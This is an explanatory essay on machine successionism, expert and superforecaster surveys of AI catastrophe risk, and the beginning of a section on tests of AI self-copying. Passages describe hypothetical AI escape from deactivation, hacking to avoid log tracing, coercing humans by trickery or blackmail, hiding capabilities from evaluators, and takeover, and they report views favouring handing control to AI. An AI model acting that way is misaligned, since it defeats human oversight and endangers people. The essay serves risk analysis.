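| Humans keep control | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Machines displace humans and flourish | 30% | 80 | −100 |
| Machines displace humans and feel nothing | 20% | −100 | −100 |
| **Expected value** | | **29** | **−25** |

The expected value is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its probability:

Ana: 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × (−100) = 29

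Ben: 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−100) = −25

Ana and Ben differ only in how they score flourishing machines, but Ana would build the machines and Ben would not. Anyone who shares their other scores should agree with Ana if they score flourishing machines above about −17.

Ana and Ben would also want different research. If engineers could shift ten percentage points of probability from the unfeeling machines to the flourishing ones, Ana's total would rise by 18 and Ben's would stay the same. Ben would change his mind only if the chance of human control rose above two-thirds.

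### Machines as heirs

Ana's view is close to that of the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his book *Mind Children*, Moravec described humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but denied that this meant oblivion. He welcomed the change because he expected the machines to "learn our skills, and share our goals and values" (quoted in *The Futurist*, 1999).

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected humans to survive for some time, living on taxes from robot companies in what he called a long, comfortable retirement. Voters would stay in charge by having laws built into the companies' software. Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to leave Earth and give up the vote.

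The laws would lose force in space, as machines far from any voter redesigned themselves. Moravec expected the machines to stay decent anyway, because a good reputation is valuable to beings that live very long and remember everyone they deal with. That gives the machines a reason to treat each other well, but it doesn't protect humans who have nothing to trade. He also wrote that competitors would probably eat any being that fell behind, and that this might routinely happen to humans who left Earth too late. If selection among the machines also changes their values, they may not keep the goals that made them seem worthy heirs.

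Robin Hanson's argument depends less on what the machines will value. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 essay for Quillette, he defines genes as whatever codes for behaviour, and says that by this definition most human genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. AI systems are now inheriting that culture, including humour, law and friendship, so he considers them literally our descendants. Evolution favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even strange ones, so he thinks fighting AI systems would be an evolutionary mistake.

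He compares the fear of AI to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those on Earth and kill them. Nobody lives in space yet, so he sees no reason to take Earth's side against one group of our descendants. He accepts that taking sides might make sense once both groups exist, so his argument is weaker for AI systems that already exist alongside people.

The strongest objection is that an evolutionary explanation of what people care about doesn't settle what they should care about. A reader of Hanson's later post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* complained that extending the word "descendant" to AI gives nobody a reason to care about AI as they care about their children. Hanson's definition is wide enough to cover a pebble knocked along by another pebble, so he needs a further test to pick out the descendants worth helping. He favours those that inherit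 the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. Machines that wiped out humanity would do badly on the third criterion, because human children are our descendants too.

Hanson also suggests that people who fear AI are treating it as an alien "other". Joe Carlsmith examines this charge in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* and finds that it depends on a factual claim. People fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to kill everyone, or to pursue goals that leave the future almost worthless. The fear is a prejudice only if they are wrong about that. So part of this apparent dispute about values is a disagreement about what the machines will do.

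Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025, goes further than Hanson. He also compares AI systems to children, and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." But people who object to extinction mostly care about the people who would die, not their DNA.

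This seems to be a minority view. In September 2025 the market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, he told a guest who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views may spread because they make AI risk less painful to think about, though that wouldn't make them false.

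### Whether the machines feel anything

Ana gives flourishing machines 80 and unfeeling machines −100, so her score depends almost entirely on whether the machines are conscious. Bostrom describes an economy that could still invent things, build cities and grow quickly, but would benefit nobody because nobody would be left to experience it. His scenario shows why someone might score the outcomes this way.

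There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and a mistake in either direction could be terrible. People might hand the future to machines that only seem to feel, or mistreat billions that do feel. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed experts on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Most of the experts doubted that a system without such experience could have welfare, meaning that its life could go well or badly. That supports Bostrom's assumption only weakly, because Caviola and Saad noticed that the answers made little use of the published arguments for the opposite view.

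Consciousness alone also doesn't make an outcome good, because a conscious machine could be miserable. A forecaster who follows Bostrom would therefore need to distinguish at least three outcomes for a world without humans: the machines feel nothing, they are mostly happy, or they mostly suffer.

### When an unaligned AI would be worth having

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), asked which unaligned systems would still use the universe well. He calls a system a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9.

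He roughly guessed that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though he thought more reflection could move that figure to zero or above 90%. By that estimate, an average unaligned system would fall far short of 90%, but some might reach it. His example is a simulated civilisation that evolved much as ours did, which might deserve control for the same reasons we do.

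Christiano treats whether an AI deserves kind treatment as a separate question from whether its goals would produce a good future, and comparing AIs to children confuses the two. He thinks an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising something like profit is as realistic a picture of AI as a child who grows up and makes art. People can believe such a system deserves protection from cruelty without wanting it to own the galaxy.

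The main objection is that this view is too pessimistic about what the systems will want. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that low estimates often come from the stereotype of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned systems to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts, so he sees little reason to think them less deserving of life and liberty. He may be right about their rights, but many people with human moral concepts have used great power badly, so sharing those concepts is weak evidence that a system would be a good successor.

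Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even if people knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably good. With an aligned AI, people would keep control and could still decide later to hand the future to machines, but they might be unable to regain control once they had given it up.

### Losing humanity as the loss

Ben thinks no amount of machine happiness makes up for the end of humanity. People who agree with him can say that a thing is always valuable to somebody, and that humans are valuable to humans. A parent wouldn't find a child's death acceptable if a happier child took its place. Another reader of Hanson's post similarly said that people are attached to particular human beings, and to humanity because of the experiences humans share.

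Ben scores both flourishing machines and machines that feel nothing at −100, so once humans were gone he wouldn't care which kind remained. Few people would go that far. But Ben could care about the machines' happiness and still oppose building them, because if he raised the score for flourishing machines to −50, his expected value would still be −10.

Another problem is that humanity will change even if no machine replaces it. People a million years from now may differ from us as much as some machines would. If Ben objects to any large change, he has to reject futures that our descendants might choose freely. If he objects only to violent or unwanted change, his scores should depend on how the change happens as well as on who is left at the end.

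Keeping control is also a different goal from keeping humanity alive. Butler imagined people living on as the machines' well-treated domestic animals, which would preserve humanity but not its control. Valuing control in itself is harder to defend if the machines are conscious. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, it would be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and being endangered by them. Moravec had already proposed building robots that enjoy serving, but whether that solves the problem or makes it worse also depends on one's values.

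### Three choices that hide values in a forecast

The definition of catastrophe is the easiest of these choices to overlook. Suppose an interviewer asks Ana and Ben for the probability of an existential catastrophe. If the term means human extinction, both say 50%. But *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value. On that definition Ben still says 50%, while Ana says 20%, because she doesn't count human extinction as a catastrophe if the machines flourish. A reader who saw only the two numbers would wrongly think Ana was more optimistic about what the machines will do.

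MacAskill gives extinction and permanent disempowerment as examples of catastrophes. But in a later essay in the series, he and Fin Moorhouse accept that a society run by AI systems could be close to the best possible, if the systems found the right moral view and acted on it. Such a society would be a catastrophe by his examples but not by his definition. The difference matters in practice because some forecasters don't regard displacement by AI as necessarily bad.

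Another choice is how much weight to give distant generations. If a forecaster reduces the value of later lives by a rate r each year, a life t years from now counts for

1 / (1 + r)^t

as much as a life today. At 1% a year, a life in 100 years counts for 37% as much, and a life in 1,000 years counts for about one part in 21,000. A steady future that never ended would be worth only about 100 years of the present, since the yearly values add up to roughly 1/r.

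Suppose delaying the machines by ten years would leave everyone 20% worse off during the delay, but would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The loss from the delay equals about two years of present life. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the whole future is worth 100 years of present life, so the lower risk is worth one year and the delay isn't worthwhile. At 0.1% a year, the lower risk is worth ten years, which is enough to justify the delay. Someone who used a rate of even 0.001% would place almost no value on galaxies that take a billion years to reach.

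The usual argument against discounting the future is that suffering is just as bad whenever it happens. The best reason to give the present extra weight is that people have special obligations to those alive now. MacAskill accepts that such obligations matter, and notes that they generally favour preventing near-term disasters. People also discount because the future might never arrive. This is reasonable, but a forecast that already includes the chance of extinction shouldn't discount for it again.

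Forecasters also have to choose whether missing a much better future counts as a loss. MacAskill divides the problem into S, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F, the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then

V = S × F

He illustrates this with S = 80% and F = 10%, which are close to his own views, so V is 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise V to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

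He adds an argument from Philip Trammell that widens the gap. A world that barely escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so the future that people save by preventing a disaster is likely to be worse than average.

These results depend on the starting value of F. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the opposing view, that a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best, "easy eutopia". On that view F might be 90%, and with S at 80%, removing the risk of catastrophe would gain 18 points while raising F to 100% would gain eight. MacAskill says we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so any figure for F is partly a guess. He thinks the strongest objection is that people may not know how to raise F, and for that reason he gives the two kinds of work roughly equal priority.

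If self-replicating robots make everyone rich but nothing else improves, our rating of that future depends on what we compare it with. It would be a huge improvement on today, but it might fall 90% short of MacAskill's ceiling on how good the future could be.

### What people say when asked

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible, and a 20% chance that someone will create one by 2030, rising to 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The questions covered only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

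The participants then supposed that someone builds the first digital mind by 2040, using machine learning. They expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly, with a median estimate that within five years these minds would have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Fifty-two participants rated what the minds' total welfare would be ten years after the first one was built. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median was 5 and the average was 4.4, while 20% expected the total to be negative.

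The optimists said that designers could build minds to be happy, and that happy minds might work better. The pessimists pointed to painful training, dull work and owners who would treat the minds as tools. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. The ratings can't be used to calculate an expected value, because the scale doesn't specify how much worse a 1 is than a 4.

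Even rating total welfare requires both a forecast and a value judgement. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering four to ten times as much weight as happiness. Two experts could both predict three units of happiness for every unit of suffering and still disagree about the total, which is positive if happiness and suffering count equally but negative under MacAskill's weights.

Caviola and Saad cite a 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues in which AI researchers and members of the US public both gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. People who agree on when such systems will exist could still disagree about what rights the systems should have.

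Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by asking what will happen before asking how good it would be. The first questions should describe outcomes in terms Ana and Ben would both accept, such as how many humans are alive in 2200, whether they can still switch the machines off, and how much of the economy the machines run. They should cover more than two outcomes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse criticise the common assumption that advanced AI will end either in total failure or in a success that takes care of everything else.

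Consciousness needs its own question because whether a machine is conscious is a matter of fact, though people may never be able to check it. Researchers could describe a particular kind of machine and ask how likely it is to feel anything. They would then ask participants to score each outcome, with separate scores for happiness and suffering. Publishing the probabilities separately from the scores would let readers substitute their own values. Different people could answer the two sets of questions, since a good forecasting record doesn't give anyone special authority on whether human extinction would be acceptable.

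## What experts and forecasters expect when asked

Calculations like Ana's and Ben's need probabilities, and one way to get them is to ask people who have studied the risks. The main surveys have asked about nanotechnology and AI rather than self-replicating factories or space probes, so they bear on replicators only indirectly. They have also found that *superforecasters*, generalists whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, give much lower odds of disaster than specialists do, and that months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind.

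### Nanotechnology in the 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008, people attending an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks answered an informal survey about disasters that might happen before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median, or middle, answers.

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
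|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate of the total risk of extinction was 19%.

Respondents put the chance that nanotechnology weapons would wipe out humanity at 5%, ten times the chance they gave for a nanotechnology accident. This fits Freitas's view that a replicator able to eat the biosphere was highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. But the weapons question covered every weapon made with molecular nanotechnology, including those that can't copy themselves, so the 5% is not an estimate of the risk from replicators.

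Respondents also expected some disasters to be much harder to survive than others. They thought a natural pandemic was the most likely disaster in the table to kill a million people, but their median estimates imply only about a one in 1,200 chance that such a pandemic would go on to kill everyone. The equivalent chance is one in five for nanotechnology weapons and one in two for AI. These figures are rough, because the medians in different columns may come from different people.

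Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They didn't say how many people answered, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most people. The medians also leave out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so they could be too high. The survey is now 18 years old and is best read as a record of what worried this group at the time.

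### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave probabilities, explained them and tried to persuade each other. The Institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

The main topics were nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI. Nanotechnology, which had tied with AI for first place in the Oxford survey, was not among them. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster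 gave 9% and 1%.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion didn't change either group's views much. Karger had called this lack of persuasion the tournament's most puzzling scientific question in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), since the participants had exchanged millions of words and had a financial incentive to persuade each other.

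Who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). One reader of the announcement suggested that experts willing to join such an odd project might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world, but nobody has tested this.

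The wording of a question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, estimated risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand.

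### The current expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come.

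The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, is more useful here because its questions covered catastrophes with the same 10% death toll as in the 2022 tournament. The experts answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid case it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares these figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, with those from the tournament.

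| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a slightly lower figure for 2100 than the AI experts of 2022 gave without that assumption. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the Institute recruited the two groups differently.

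The Institute points out that rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely in these forecasts. Forecasters on both sides of the debate attributed this to governments and society having less time to adapt. But speed may not explain the whole difference. A forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation or fiercer competition, and slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily remove those.

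The experts also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

Forecasters thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups mostly expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Some forecasters thought a few disasters of this size would prompt governments to act before anything killed 10% of humanity.

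### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Critics of the 2022 tournament suggested that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

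The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended several of them.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere.

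The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. (The world economy was about $85 trillion in 2019.)

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
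| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to the small movement towards agreement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had released its GPT-4 model shortly before the project began.

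Another participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without killing everyone, at least at first. Butler's future, in which people live on as the machines' domestic animals, would not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition. A low forecast can therefore mean that the forecaster expects people to stay in charge, or only that they expect people to survive.

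The sceptics often argued that killing every last person would be extremely hard. To test whether this was the main disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The ratio is smaller than for extinction but still very large, which suggests that the groups' main disagreement was about something else.

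Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Many sceptics took the risk seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer time. These were:

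- human extinction, through deliberate misuse of AI, the AI's own intentions or an accident;
- a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level because of AI;
- a fall in well-being because of AI, to below 4 out of 10 in the median country. The actual figure for 2020 to 2022 was about 5.7.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
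| From 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% to get the chance of a bad outcome implied by each group's forecasts, which is 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Adding up the first three rows instead gives 39.6% and 39%, which makes the groups look even closer. The two methods give different results because each figure is a separate median, and medians don't have to add up to 100%.

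The concerned group expects the danger to come this century, and thinks that people who survive it will probably be safe afterwards. The sceptics expect the risk to be spread over the whole millennium. The timing matters for policy because we would need to act now on a risk in the 2040s, but could learn more before acting on one in the 2400s.

The groups also differed on which kind of disaster was more likely. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to less than 0.1%, and their medians for a severe fall in well-being add up to 6.5%. The concerned group's medians add up to 15.5% for extinction and 3% for a severe fall in well-being. The similar thousand-year totals therefore overstate the agreement, at least for anyone who considers extinction much worse than a severe fall in well-being.

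Rosenberg and colleagues then asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said "never". These dates are forecasts of who will hold power, not of catastrophe, because some participants didn't consider displacement bad.

The sceptics' late date is surprising, because both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would take the other 350 years, the sceptics gave several reasons:

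- AI might still need people for a small number of important tasks.
- Physical skills might take much longer to develop than mental ones, and an AI would need them to control resources in the physical world.
- People might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. The median sceptic put the chance of this at about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The first two reasons are claims about closure (the share of its own needs that a replicating system can supply). If AI systems still needed people to run mines and repair power stations, people could stop them from spreading. Some concerned participants replied that an AI could get people to do the physical work by paying, tricking or blackmailing them. That might be enough to seize power, but an AI that killed everyone would lose its workers, so it would need robots first. Binder's estimated doubling times suggest that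 the wait for robots might be short once full automation begins.

### The question most likely to narrow the gap

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, nearer-term questions whose answers might change someone's view of the risk by 2100. They turned the best into forecasting questions, most of which will have answers by 2030. For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it was.

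The table shows a selection of the median answers. For comparison, the groups began at 0.1% and 25%.

| Possible event by 2030 | Chance of yes: sceptics | Chance of yes: concerned | Catastrophe if yes: sceptics | Catastrophe if yes: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unasked, an AI writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 30% |
| A robot builds a complex model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 25% |
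| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage in three days | 3% | 17% | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical way to align AI | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |

Most of these answers would leave the groups about as far apart as before. For example, an accepted theory of alignment would greatly reassure the concerned group, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast. Each group cared more about whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

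The strongest *convergent* crux, meaning one that should bring the groups closer together on average, was about AI systems copying themselves. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things:

1. make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help;
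2. obtain the resources they need to run and to copy themselves;
3. avoid deactivation when they are running outside a controlled environment.

The evaluators could reach this conclusion from realistic tests, so the answer could be yes even if no AI had ever escaped. Researchers now test these abilities.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that the answer is yes | 1% | 25% |
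| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.1% | 22.8% |

If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold, though an appendix to the study gives a smaller rise, to 0.25%. If the answer were no, the median sceptic's estimate would stay the same, but the concerned group's would fall slightly because several more years would have passed without these abilities appearing. Both groups think no is more likely, so most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group lowering its estimate.

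The concerned group's median forecast seems not to change if the answer is yes, but some members' forecasts would change a lot, in both directions. Five members would raise theirs by 5 to 20 percentage points. Another, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Ume, would go from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass the tests would also be clever enough to hide its abilities, so a model that openly passed would probably be safe. This assumes that models will be good at hiding their abilities by the time they can copy themselves. If they can copy themselves first, passing the tests would be a sign of danger.

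The sceptics disagreed among themselves too. One would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, because a single mistake or angry person could release an AI that spread like a virus and that nobody could find. Another thought a yes wouldn't mean much, because the models might only barely pass and people would respond by improving their safeguards.

Some concerned participants thought avoiding deactivation would be the hardest of the three abilities. One pointed out that a copy running on rented cloud computers leaves logs that investigators can follow, so the AI would have to find other machines, perhaps by hacking into them. OpenClaw agents can also be traced through such logs.

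### Blake and Yael

Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and measured how far this question would narrow the disagreement within each pair. They illustrate the method with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake (the sceptic) and Yael (the concerned participant).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
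| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Participants didn't give the figures in the last row. The researchers calculated them from the others, because a person's present forecast should equal the average of their forecasts for yes and no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For Yael this gives

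(22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) / 0.685 = 19.4

A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, while a no would bring them closer together. To find the expected gap, the researchers needed a single probability for yes, so they pooled the two forecasts. They first converted each to odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.1765, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.4599. The geometric mean of the two is

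√(0.1765 × 0.4599) = 0.2849

Converting back to a probability gives 0.2849/1.2849, or 22.17%. The expected gap is then

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.66

So the gap should shrink by about one percentage point, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues instead give an expected gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%. The reason is that they don't measure disagreement by subtracting one forecast from the other. They use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much accuracy a person loses by using one probability when another is correct. They add Blake's loss if Yael is right to Yael's loss if Blake is right. For two forecasts p and q, the total is

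D = (p − q) × log( [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)] )

With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.493 now, 0.696 if the answer is yes and 0.401 if it is no. The expected value is 0.466. This is a 5.3% drop from today's value, which matches the published 5.35% apart from rounding. The 21.48 figure seems to come from taking 5.35% off the original 22.7 points. That mixes two measures, so 21.66 is the better estimate of the gap in percentage points.

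The pooled probability also matters more than it seems to. If we use Yael's own 31.5% for the chance of yes, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction. If Yael did expect that, Yael should change the forecast today. During the project, one sceptic realised that they had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and so immediately raised it tenfold.

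With Blake's 15% probability of a yes, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The predicted convergence therefore depends on giving some weight to Blake's view that a yes is unlikely, and Yael has no reason to expect the gap to narrow.

The effect is small, but no other question did nearly as well. Participants answered two versions of this question, and one or the other was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The runner-up, about an AI that writes better AI without being asked, was best for seven pairs.

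### Whether explosive growth would be a warning

One question extended beyond 2030 and bears directly on self-replicating industry. The question was whether, by 2070, the world economy would in some year be at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. In Binder's model of full automation, growth easily exceeds this threshold.

The median sceptic gave a 2% chance and the median concerned participant gave 43%. The highest estimate from a sceptic was 11.2%, below the lowest from a concerned participant, which was 15%.

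But participants couldn't agree on what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Two members of the concerned group show how this could happen:

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 15% growth by 2070 | 35% | 52% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 60% | 1% |
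| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% |

Vincent thought economically useful AI and dangerous AI would have a lot in common, so explosive growth would be a sign of danger. Stella noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth of 15% would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Stella thought methods that worked on those systems would probably work on later ones too.

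Stella reads the question correctly, but 1% seems too low. People might keep control through one year of rapid growth and then lose it, and if robot factories are doubling every year, there would be little time to correct a mistake. Vincent's answer hardly distinguishes machines that people control from machines that they don't. A better question would ask separately whether robots are building most new robots and whether people can still stop them.

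### How much weight the forecasts can bear

With 22 participants, one or two people can change a median. Rosenberg and colleagues tested their rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups at random from the same participants, and found that many of the rankings depended on chance. They had also selected participants for their strong disagreement, and had found them through the earlier tournament and personal recommendations. The medians of 0.12% and 20% therefore describe these two groups and are weak evidence of what AI researchers or forecasters in general believe.

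The conditional forecasts are even less reliable, partly because the researchers calculated every "if no" figure from the other answers. If Yael had given an "if yes" figure of 25% instead of 30.5%, the "if no" figure would have been 21.9%, and the expected reduction in disagreement would have been 1.7% instead of 5.3%. The researchers excluded 13 of 647 cases because the answers implied something impossible or absurd, such as a probability below zero.

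Participants also gave different answers when they had longer to think. They had about ten minutes for most questions and about an hour for a few. One question in both sets asked about two AI disasters, the second much worse than the first. With ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if both disasters happened was 37%, up from its starting estimate of 25%. With an hour, it was 17%, below the starting estimate.

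People also did not always predict their own reactions correctly. Concerned participants often said that particular government policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but a few lowered their forecasts substantially during the project because politicians had started paying attention.

Most of the evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes from questions about world politics that people could check within two years. By 2031, most of the cruxes will have answers, and it will be clearer which group understood the near future better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a better understanding of the near future should count when judging the same people's forecasts for 2100.

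## What tests of AI self-copying have shown

The forecasters' question for 2030 is whether leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, obtain the resources they need and avoid deactivation. Researchers have found that several models can now put a working AI system on another computer, and some can take over the computing power they need on a test network. But researchers have hardly tested whether models can keep running when someone is trying to stop them.

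### The first tests

In 2023 METR gave four simple AI agents 12 tasks related to copying and obtaining resources. The agents could finish only the easiest ones.

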